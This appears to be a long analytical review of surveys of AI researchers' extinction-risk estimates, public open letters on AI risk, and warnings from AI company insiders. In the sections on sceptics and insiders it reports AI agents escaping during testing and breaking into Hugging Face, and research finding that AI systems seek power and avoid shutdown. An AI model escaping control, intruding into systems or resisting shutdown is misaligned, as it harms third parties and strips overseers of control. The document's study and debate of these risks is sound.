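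The surveys are now old, and some of the participants' forecasts were too slow. In 2023 they expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2025 a quarter of the experts on another panel still gave AI a 30 per cent chance or less of solving one of the famous Millennium Prize problems by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one in September 2026. Experts who misjudged the pace of AI may still be right about its danger, but their risk estimates deserve less trust.

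### How the question and the choice of expert move the numbers

In a University College London survey, AI researchers answered the question "What worries you most about AI?" in their own words. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that, of their 3,718 answers, 3.4 per cent named existential risk and 4 per cent the alignment or control of AI. Malicious use was the most common concern, at 10.6 per cent, and more people complained about hype than about extinction. Karanam calls this a corrective to the headlines. The survey team thought that "the loud voices of a few powerful people" were drowning out the range of researchers' views (Tech Brew, 2025).

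The result is compatible with a median estimate of a 5 per cent chance of extinction. A researcher who gives extinction that chance and thinks a flood of fake videos is certain may well name the videos. People tend to answer an open question with what comes to mind first, so their answers are a poor guide to how probable they think a less pressing danger is.

The format in which people give an estimate can greatly change it. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, college graduates without special expertise gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance of human extinction when they answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples of rare events to guide them, the median was about 750,000 times lower, or roughly 1 in 15 million, according to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025). Grace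 and colleagues think AI researchers may be less suggestible because they are used to numbers, and note that participants who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. But their own surveys used percentages, and even a much smaller effect of the same kind would change the results substantially.

The results also depend on who is asked. Every row of this table except the last comes from Grace and colleagues' own survey or from earlier studies they review. The last row is from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments.

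| Who answered | Year | Outcome | Median estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38 per cent |
| Nuclear and biological risk experts | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 2 per cent |
| AI conference authors | 2019 | "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 2 per cent |
| AI experts | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3 per cent |
| General existential risk experts | 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 4.75 per cent |
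| AI conference authors | 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 5 per cent |
| Audience at a Harvard event | 2025–26 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | 40–60 per cent |

People who choose to attend an event about extinction are unusually likely to expect it, and so, less obviously, are some groups treated as experts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group made up largely of junior AI professionals with views common in the AI safety community. Three quarters of them gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10 per cent chance, about twice the share among the conference authors of 2023.

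Superforecasters have the best evidence of general forecasting skill, but it comes from questions that resolve within a few years, and no one can check how well they forecast extinction. They also don't always expect slower progress than specialists do. In spring 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to succeed by 2028 at 80 per cent of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, two years earlier than the median expert did, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

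That comparison comes from the institute's standing panel, which began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that members spend a median of 44 minutes on each survey and have written 460,000 words explaining their answers. But the first three rounds covered the pace of AI progress, its use in science and its adoption, so they reveal little about the experts' views on extinction. The institute also had to correct its first report, which presented 23 per cent as the experts' probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. The figure was actually their forecast of the share of the panel that would pick the rapid scenario as the closest match. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that the institute changed the wording after readers complained.

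Governments may instead consult national security specialists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* covers a 2026 survey of these specialists, in which 61 per cent thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had already reached the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. They answered before that summer's security incidents.

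### Knowledge or self-selection

Estimates of the risk, which people in the field call "P(doom)", run from almost zero to almost certainty. To explain the spread, Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at the AI conference NeurIPS, and received 111 responses (about 10 per cent). Two thirds of the respondents were academics. Around ten were AI safety researchers, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship that also supported the survey.

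The answers fell into two clusters. Some participants saw AI as a tool with no goals of its own that its owners can always turn off. Others expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The second group knew more about safety research. Nearly two thirds of all participants knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that a system with almost any goal has reason to protect itself and gain resources. Of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent thought people could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

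Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. That may be right, but the link is weaker than Field implies. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity with the concept accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in answers.

Self-selection could produce the same pattern. People who already fear AI are more likely to read about how it might go wrong, and some go on to study it professionally. Field acknowledges that such people may also have been more willing to take the survey. The few safety researchers in the sample knew the ideas best and worried most, and because the sample was so small, they could account for much of the correlation.

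The survey included an experiment in which Field randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts, including a passage by Stuart Russell on why AI systems might pursue the wrong goals and a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Opinions hardly changed, whichever text people read. This is weak evidence that ignorance is not the main obstacle, since Russell's passage should otherwise have changed at least some opinions. But people learn little from a few minutes of reading, and only 87 participants got past that stage.

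The most worried participants were slightly less familiar with technical machine learning, so a sceptic could also reverse the knowledge explanation and argue that perhaps they worry because they know less about how the systems work. Finding out which explanation is right would require following the same researchers for years as they learned more about both subjects.

### The sceptics' case

Sceptics rarely argue that extinction is impossible. Yann LeCun put the chance below 0.01 per cent, according to TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity*. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the will to dominate. Natural selection gave humans a drive to survive and to rise above others, they wrote, but engineers need not build that drive into a machine. LeCun has also long maintained that language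 models understand too little of the physical world, and plan too poorly, to lead to human-level intelligence. If so, the dangerous systems would have some other design, and their designers could build in limits from the start.

Defenders of the extinction argument reply that, given instrumental convergence, a system needs no inborn drive to survive. The disagreement is therefore about whether trained systems will pursue goals persistently enough for this to matter. In 2023 the conference authors put the chance that even some leading systems would take actions to gain power by 2043 below 50%. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), research had shown by September 2026 that AI systems tend to seek power, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. These findings count against the view that such behaviour has to be designed in, but they do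 not settle whether people could stop a system that behaved this way.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, and most cautiously where mistakes could do serious harm. In their view, a system that misread instructions disastrously would fail at small jobs long before anyone trusted it with large ones. They also think engineers can use ordinary safeguards, such as audits, monitoring and restricted access, to limit what a system can do, even if they never perfect its goals.

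The events of summer 2026 can be read as evidence for either view. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped while OpenAI was still testing them, before any customer had decided to trust them. Caution among the organisations that adopt AI is little protection against such an escape. But people noticed the break-in, and nobody died. Gulf News reports that OpenAI then stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August and resumed under tighter controls, which is roughly how Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to learn from accidents.

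Other optimists in the Los Angeles Times account say even a very strong AI would need people to build and control things in the physical world, so dangerous attempts would be easy to stop. But Geoffrey Hinton thinks an AI could cause chaos just by talking to people.

Some critics suspect the motives of people who warn about the risk, because frightening predictions make AI companies' products look powerful, and Anthropic and OpenAI were both expected to sell shares to the public soon. That is a fair reason to discount what a company says about itself, but a weak one for dismissing academics such as Russell who have been saying similar things for years. Critics also complain that talk of extinction distracts people from job losses and discrimination. Someone can hold that view about priorities without having any view on how likely extinction is.

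### The percentages of September 2026

Researchers' private estimates of the risk became front-page news in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Hinton told the BBC that 10 per cent seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that it would be "very foolish" to assume 1 per cent. He added in the same interview, quoted in NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

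Hinton has shortened the period of his estimate without changing the percentage. He earlier gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance over three decades, a figure repeated in The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026) reports that he now expects the danger within ten years or less, having once thought it 30 to 50 years away. Even a 10 per cent chance within a decade is a higher risk per year than a 20 per cent chance over three decades.

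Others gave higher estimates. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10 per cent and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind, who said about 50 per cent with no time limit, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly said 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, another veteran of AI safety research, gave no percentage but now saw "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

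Averaging these figures would be a mistake because Hubinger's covers ten years, while Williams's covers three and depends on a condition that may not hold. Most of these people also chose to work on AI safety, so, like the Harvard audience, they are not a representative sample of AI researchers. Those who publicly changed their views that month were mainly people who were already worried.

Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, told the news agency AFP that such percentages were "absolutely unscientific". Narayanan and Kapoor had given the fullest version of this objection in a 2024 essay. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire because many houses have burned down, and an astronomer can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from a tested theory of how asteroids move. AI extinction has no past cases and no such theory, so forecasters have only personal judgement,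 and nobody can check whether they are good at it. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should not base policy on the numbers. Hinton has offered some support for the objection. As Fisher and Severini note, he once attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and explained his own fears by being "mildly depressed".

The objection that these estimates are imprecise is correct, since nobody has grounds for preferring 10 per cent to 5 or 20. But it applies just as much to LeCun's 0.01 per cent. The numbers are best taken as a rough report of how worried someone is. A government that ignores them still has to decide how much to spend on preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. Abbass considers the situation controllable but wants governments to regulate anyway.

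### Where researchers agree

Researchers come closest to consensus on doing more safety research. In the AI Impacts surveys, the share who wanted society to give it a higher priority rose from 49 per cent in 2016 to 68 per cent in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2023. In Field's survey, 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 17 per cent thought safety work often wastes time.

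Support for more safety research is weaker evidence of concern about existential risk than it may seem. Grace and colleagues defined safety research as any work aimed mainly at reducing the risks of AI, so someone who cared only about biased hiring software could ask for more of it. They also described to participants Russell's worry that an advanced system will do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. A majority called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, but participants did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. In Field's survey, 43 per cent of participants thought catastrophic risks were generally overstated, and at least a fifth of all participants held both that view and the view that researchers should be concerned.

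Most researchers accept that extinction is possible, but a large minority doubt that it is worth taking seriously. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists, which had a response rate of about 5 per cent, only 36 per cent found it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". None of the broad surveys found that most researchers think extinction is likely.

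AI researchers were split on policy. In a 2023 survey, 35 per cent of participants said slower progress would make them more optimistic about humanity's future, 39 per cent said faster progress would, and the rest preferred the current speed. In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Seventy per cent opposed halting research towards AGI until developers could fully control it. About three quarters doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce AGI, so a halt may have seemed premature to them.

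Opinion may have changed since then. The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, soon after the public argument over extinction. *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, published by the Romanian site Playtech, reports that 30 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33 per cent found it somewhat plausible. Nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. Almost half of the researchers still expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. Even a perfectly random sample of 103 people could be off by ten percentage points.

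## Open letters and short public statements

A researcher can safely give extinction a 10 per cent chance in an anonymous survey, but saying so in public is harder because colleagues may scoff and employers may object. Many people can therefore share a worry while each supposes that the others don't. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, gave roughly this reason for publishing its *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence warning about extinction, in May 2023. The preamble says that people can find the most severe risks difficult to talk about, and that the statement is meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take those risks seriously. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, has almost the same phrase.

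An open letter shows which researchers are worried about existential risk from AI and willing to say so publicly, whereas an anonymous survey can show only what share of them are worried. Readers of the letter also know that employers, journalists and officials have seen the names, which makes it harder to dismiss the next person who speaks up as a crank.

### How one cautious person can silence the rest

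In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described how a group's behaviour can depend on small differences between its members. In his model each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Suppose ten AI researchers are all privately worried, and their thresholds for speaking publicly run from 0 to 9. The researcher with a threshold of 0 speaks first, which prompts the one with a threshold of 1. Those two prompt the one with a threshold of 2, and so on until all ten have spoken.

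If the second researcher is slightly more cautious, with a threshold of 2 instead of 1, only the first researcher speaks, because everyone else is waiting for at least two people to speak. This one change reduces the number who speak from ten to one. A journalist would probably describe the first group as a profession in revolt, but would see only one eccentric researcher in the second.

An organiser can avoid this by collecting signatures privately. If asked whether they would sign a statement alongside nine others, all ten people agree, since nobody's threshold is above 9. The organiser then publishes the ten names together, so nobody has to be the second to speak. When people speak one at a time, they stop at the first gap in the thresholds, but an organiser can look for the largest group whose members would all sign together. As in an assurance game, silence and speaking out can both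 be stable, and collecting signatures privately moves the group from silence to speaking out.

Famous signatories help for a related reason. If the others count the first speaker as two people, all ten members of the more cautious group end up speaking too.

The organisers of the AI statements used this method. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) approached hundreds of leading researchers and industry figures weeks before it released its call for a pause. The method fails if people will sign only alongside more signatories than any list could attract, or if someone publishes the list while it is still short. It also treats speaking out as a yes-or-no choice, whereas signatories have to accept particular wording, which differs greatly among the four best-known AI statements.

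### Four texts

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) is the longest and most specific of these statements. It calls on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause should be public and verifiable and include every key developer, and governments should impose a moratorium if the companies do not act quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check that companies followed them. Longer-term requests include new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The main text does not use the word "extinction", though one of its questions is whether to build "nonhuman minds" that might replace people. The letter also quotes OpenAI's remark that independent review before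 training might become important "at some point", and argues that this point has already arrived.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) took nearly the opposite approach and published a one-sentence statement. David Krueger, then an AI researcher at Cambridge, had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree to it. In 22 words, the signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They accepted that extinction is possible and that preventing it deserves priority, but took no position on how likely it is or what governments should do. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, professors from Chinese universities, climate scientists and a former president of Estonia.

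The Global Call for AI Red Lines came out on 22 September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage it. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on prohibitions that no AI developer or user may breach, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The text does not list the prohibitions. The campaign's website, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, gives examples, such as banning AI control of nuclear launches and banning systems that copy or improve themselves without human permission, but the organisers leave the choice to scientists and diplomats. Signatories include the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. The launch announcement, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), presented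 the range of signatories as a sign that concern had spread from AI scientists to economists, diplomats and human rights advocates.

A month later, FLI published the 30-word Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists supporters who rarely appear together, including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, a former head of the American armed forces; and Prince Harry. FLI also released an American poll in which 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5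 per cent supported the current lack of regulation. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, cited the second figure to claim that 95 per cent of Americans don't want a race, which counts everyone who did not endorse the status quo as an opponent of racing.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes the center's own one-sentence statement as an attempt to establish consensus about the risk, the pause letter as a request for a specific policy on a clear timetable, and the superintelligence statement as a combination of consensus and a call for action.

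| Text | Signatures | Signatories from AI companies | Notable absentees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | 31,810 | The head of Stability AI | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Hundreds at launch; CAIS gives no total | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Inflection AI and Stability AI | Meta's leaders |
| Red Lines call, September 2025 | More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations | OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's head of information security and the Chinese company Z.ai | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
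| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | 71,390 or 134,015 | None among the names FLI publicised at launch | The heads of the leading companies |

The signature totals are uncertain. FLI's list of open letters gives 134,015 signatures for the superintelligence statement, but the statement's own website has shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō. Struckman and Kupiec wrote in 2023 that the pause letter had more than 50,000 signatures, far above FLI's present figure, perhaps because the earlier count included names that FLI had not yet checked. The totals are also hard to compare because anyone could add a name to FLI's letters online, while the Red Lines organisers invited only people and organisations "of significant standing or achievement".

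### What company leaders will sign

The table suggests that the heads of AI companies will sign statements about the risk from AI but not calls to halt its development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the extinction statement, and none of them signed the pause letter. Altman complained that the letter lacked "most technical nuance" about where a pause was needed. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, declined to sign the pause letter, saying that asking one group to pause would not solve the problem, but signed the extinction statement weeks later.

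People who sign open letters usually give up little by doing so. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) counts more than 1,800 chief executives among the pause letter's supporters, but acknowledges that only a very small number of developers could train the systems it covered. Hardly any of those executives would therefore have had to stop anything. Elon Musk signed the letter, and TAG24's *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI* recounts that he then created his own AI laboratory, xAI.

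Supporters of the Red Lines call asked for binding prohibitions. They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder; and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* also found past or present staff of Baidu, xAI and Google DeepMind on the list. Z.ai, which develops AI models in China, signed as a company. But the supporters had not agreed to any particular prohibition, and some possible ones resembled limits their employers had already adopted. For example, OpenAI's policy was to halt development of a model with critical hacking abilities until it had specified adequate safeguards.

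The pattern holds fairly well for the chief executives of the leading Western companies and less well for their senior staff. Four texts are too few to show why. The two with the clearest demands both came from FLI, so the executives may have been avoiding FLI rather than the demands. The Red Lines call weakens that explanation, because other organisations ran it and the same executives still didn't sign, though perhaps nobody asked them to. Self-interest would explain the pattern, since a warning about extinction restricts nobody. Honest disagreement would too, because an executive can believe that AI might kill everyone and also that a prohibition would fail or make things worse.

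In September 2026, two months after employees of the leading companies signed Pacing the Frontier, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for "pacing" AI development. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, objected in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing the approach to superintelligence does not address the threat of extinction, and that only a worldwide ban would.

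### Agreement without shared reasons

People who sign the same statement for different reasons have what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorized agreement. For example, judges can agree on who should win a case without agreeing on a theory of law, and governments with incompatible philosophies adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed in 2021 that people working on AI policy should cooperate despite their disagreements. They worried about a split between those who study present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those who study the long-term dangers of much more capable systems. If the two groups quarrelled in public, they argued, officials might treat both as interest groups rather than as a community of experts. Their example was nanotechnology, where a dispute between two scientists in 2003 left the public with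 a caricature of the whole field. By contrast, the scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s agreed closely on what they wanted, built relationships with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

Stix and Maas thought an incompletely theorized agreement makes sense when nobody can settle the underlying dispute soon and a shared practical problem is urgent. They thought the two camps could agree on norms for publishing risky research, rules for military AI, and measures against disinformation and manipulation. For example, two people might support the same rule that researchers publish less about a powerful language model, one because criminals could use it tomorrow and the other because they fear what openly available systems might do in 20 years.

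Stix and Maas also listed the drawbacks of such an agreement. It may break down unexpectedly because nobody has worked out its limits. It may cut short an argument that would have led both sides to a better policy. If its wording is too general, people lose the chance to resolve their differences and get no usable policy in return. They therefore wanted these agreements to concern concrete policies rather than principles.

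The extinction statement drew broad support but gives little guidance. A minister could accept every word of it and still not know whether to fund research, license developers or ban something. The pause letter calls for specific action that a minister could take immediately, but this required reasons and details, any of which a potential signatory could reject.

The superintelligence statement is a compromise between these approaches. It names something to prohibit and leaves the reasons to a preamble, where they range from economic obsolescence to extinction. The signatories' comments in Hardin's announcement show that they read it very differently. Bengio wants scientists to work out how to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Stuart Russell wrote that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Johnnie Moore,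 an evangelical leader, called the creation of superintelligent machines immoral and completely unnecessary. If researchers one day showed that they could control such a system, Bengio and Russell might want to lift the prohibition, while Moore presumably would not. Until then, the coalition could hold together despite this disagreement.

### Why people signed the pause letter

The best evidence of what signatories think comes from Struckman and Kupiec, two computer science students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In the spring of 2023 they emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter, including the first hundred whose email addresses were public and nearly every early signatory with a link to MIT. They received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 of the signatories, who ranged from retired academics to chief executives and lived on five continents.

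Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, doubted that any signatory expected one. Several did not think a pause was the right request. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears and talked instead about misinformation, people's emotional attachment to chatbots, lost jobs, environmental damage and the power of a few large companies. By contrast, James Koppel thought that even a 1 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build it.

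The signatories all believed that companies were moving too fast. Some hoped to reach developers. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". In Granovetter's model, an early speaker similarly makes it easier for the next person to speak. Other signatories hoped to reach the public or governments. Alan Winfield said that a thousand signatures would make no difference but that regulators would. None of them thought governments could leave AI entirely to the market, but their preferred remedies ranged from more transparency about training data to controls like those on nuclear and biological weapons.

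This was a small student project for a university course. Only about a quarter of the people the students contacted took part, and those who did may have been unusually keen to explain their reservations. The early signatories, whom FLI had approached personally, may also differ from the thousands who signed later, but it was the early names that gave the letter its authority.

If the interviews are representative, readers were wrong to take each signature as support for a pause. They could reasonably conclude that many experts were alarmed by the speed of development, but not that those experts feared extinction or agreed on a remedy. A shorter statement reduces this problem because it has fewer claims to disagree with, but Russell and Moore still interpreted the same 30 words differently.

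### Criticisms and the organisers' replies

Many critics accused the organisers of feeding hype. The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru called the pause letter sensationalist, and later objected to being warned about AI by people who had put billions of dollars into building it. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) raised the possibility of a "marketing ploy" in its web address. FLI replied that AI systems already matched people at many tasks and that it knew of no natural barrier to further progress, but admitted that it might be wrong about how soon more general systems would arrive.

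The accusation is most plausible for executives who signed the extinction statement, since signing it committed them to nothing specific. It fits the superintelligence statement badly, because few companies would advertise a product by asking governments to forbid it. Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* reports that the campaigners were targeting companies such as Google, OpenAI and Meta.

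Critics complained that such warnings distract from present harms. FLI answered that people could work on both, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for American action against misleading claims about AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, said much the same about the extinction statement. Gebru co-wrote the first work cited in the pause letter's footnotes, a paper on the dangers of language models. The drafters evidently saw present harms as part of their case, but they did not persuade her.

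False signatures embarrassed the organisers of the pause letter. Somebody shared it on social media before the embargo ended, and pranksters added people who had never agreed to sign. Within days, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) admitted this, said it had improved its checks, and vouched for the names at the top of the list. FLI now filters out spam and duplicates, confirms email addresses and has staff review each name, but it calls a signature "verified" only if it has contacted the person directly or found a public declaration. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) had less trouble with a shorter list. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) explained that the organisers had confirmed signatories by email or through personal contact. Common knowledge depends on trust in the list, and each name is weaker evidence of support if readers suspect that some are fake.

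Critics also found the demands too vague to carry out. Nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4", and FLI suggested measuring it by the amount of computation in a training run. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed the superintelligence statement, describes a broader argument over that statement. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, argued that nobody could enforce the prohibition without a global body holding almost unchecked power, and that such a body might be worse than the danger. Ball also thought the condition about proving safety would make existing research impossible, and would have kept quiet about a simple declaration that nobody should ever build superintelligence. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed that the drafters added the condition to win over people like Ball.

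Scott Alexander, another blogger, answered that people can state their values first and make a plan later, once they know how many others care. Tegmark compared the demand to the campaign against child labour, whose supporters did not begin by defining "child" or "labour". Ball replied that a ban on child labour is much easier to enforce.

Alexander and Tegmark are right that a public demand need not be a draft law, but their argument justifies vagueness only at the start. Nobody has specified who decides when there is a "broad scientific consensus" on safety, as the superintelligence statement requires, and somebody will have to. Researchers are now so divided about the risk that a consensus either way is hard to imagine, and under the statement's wording, continued disagreement would keep the prohibition in force indefinitely. Some signatories would be happy with that, but others might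 not have realised they were asking for an indefinite prohibition.

The most obvious criticism of the pause letter is that no pause followed. A year later, FLI observed that companies had invested vast sums in training even larger systems. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, dismissed the letter as virtue signalling. FLI had argued early on that the letter could "help channel the political will" for regulation, and noted that the Center for AI and Digital Policy had asked American regulators to stop new GPT releases in the same week. That is weak evidence of the letter's influence, because the centre's president, Marc Rotenberg, was one of its signatories. Governments did start paying more attention to AI that spring, but ChatGPT was only a few months old and GPT-4 only a week old when the letter appeared, so it is hard to separate the letter's effect from that of the technology itself.

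Mowshowitz thinks the pause letter did harm. He did not sign it but was glad at the time that it existed, a reaction he now considers a mistake. In his view, the letter weakened the extinction statement that followed, and opponents have used it for years to mock anyone who worries about advanced AI as someone who wanted to stop everything in 2023. His account is one participant's impression, but it identifies a real drawback of asking for something specific and not getting it. The extinction statement could not fail in the same way because its signatories set no deadline.

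The Red Lines organisers did set a deadline, the end of 2026. By July they had held six workshops in five countries and dealt with diplomats from more than twenty. They reported that the same six areas of concern came up "independently" at every workshop, including loss of control, hacking and help with making weapons of mass destruction. One campaign convened all the workshops, so the agreement is less impressive than it sounds. The organisers' own plan for the end of the year was also more modest than the text their supporters had signed. They aimed for a UN resolution inviting negotiations, or a joint statement by willing governments to begin them, rather than a finished agreement.

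## Warnings from inside the AI companies

People who work at AI companies know things about unreleased systems that outside scientists can only guess at. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face staff detected and stopped them, but OpenAI traced the attack to one of its own tests days later. Employees who warn the public may also lose their jobs or their colleagues' goodwill, which makes their concern easier to believe. However, many of them own shares in their companies, and warning that a product might overwhelm humanity also makes it sound impressive, which could raise the value of those shares.

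A warning is weak evidence of sincerity if an insincere person would probably have given it too. Suppose an observer thinks an executive is equally likely to be sincere or insincere. If 90 per cent of sincere executives would sign a certain statement, and so would 80 per cent of insincere ones, a signature raises the probability of sincerity only from 50 to 53 per cent. If 30 per cent of sincere executives would do something expensive, but only 3 per cent of insincere ones would, doing it raises the probability from 50 to 91 per cent.

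Insiders can be sincere in their warnings and still be wrong. They are best placed to know how much AI is speeding up their own research, but they have much less of an advantage in judging whether a future system would kill everyone.

### The right to warn

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories listed risks as severe as human extinction, and wrote that companies knew much more about these risks than they were required to tell governments or the public. Whistleblower laws were little help, because they mainly protect people who report crimes, and most of what worried the employees was legal.

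They wanted companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted companies to tolerate open criticism and not punish anyone who went public after other channels had failed.

OpenAI had been telling departing staff that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the signatories, refused when he left, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI withdrew the threat in May 2024 after journalists exposed it, and he kept his shares.

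### Pacing the Frontier

The next large employee statement was a petition about the speed of AI development. Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that employees circulated it across nearly a dozen companies. The employees published it on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that AI could help create "a dramatically better future". It also reports that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and warns of "a real risk" that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. It argues that society may need "the option to buy time", but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the means to slow everyone down together. Its signatories therefore ask the US government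 to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

The AI workers asking for Washington's help are not asking anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause. They also do not specify the tools. One might be a reliable way for a country to check how much computing power its rivals are using to train new models.

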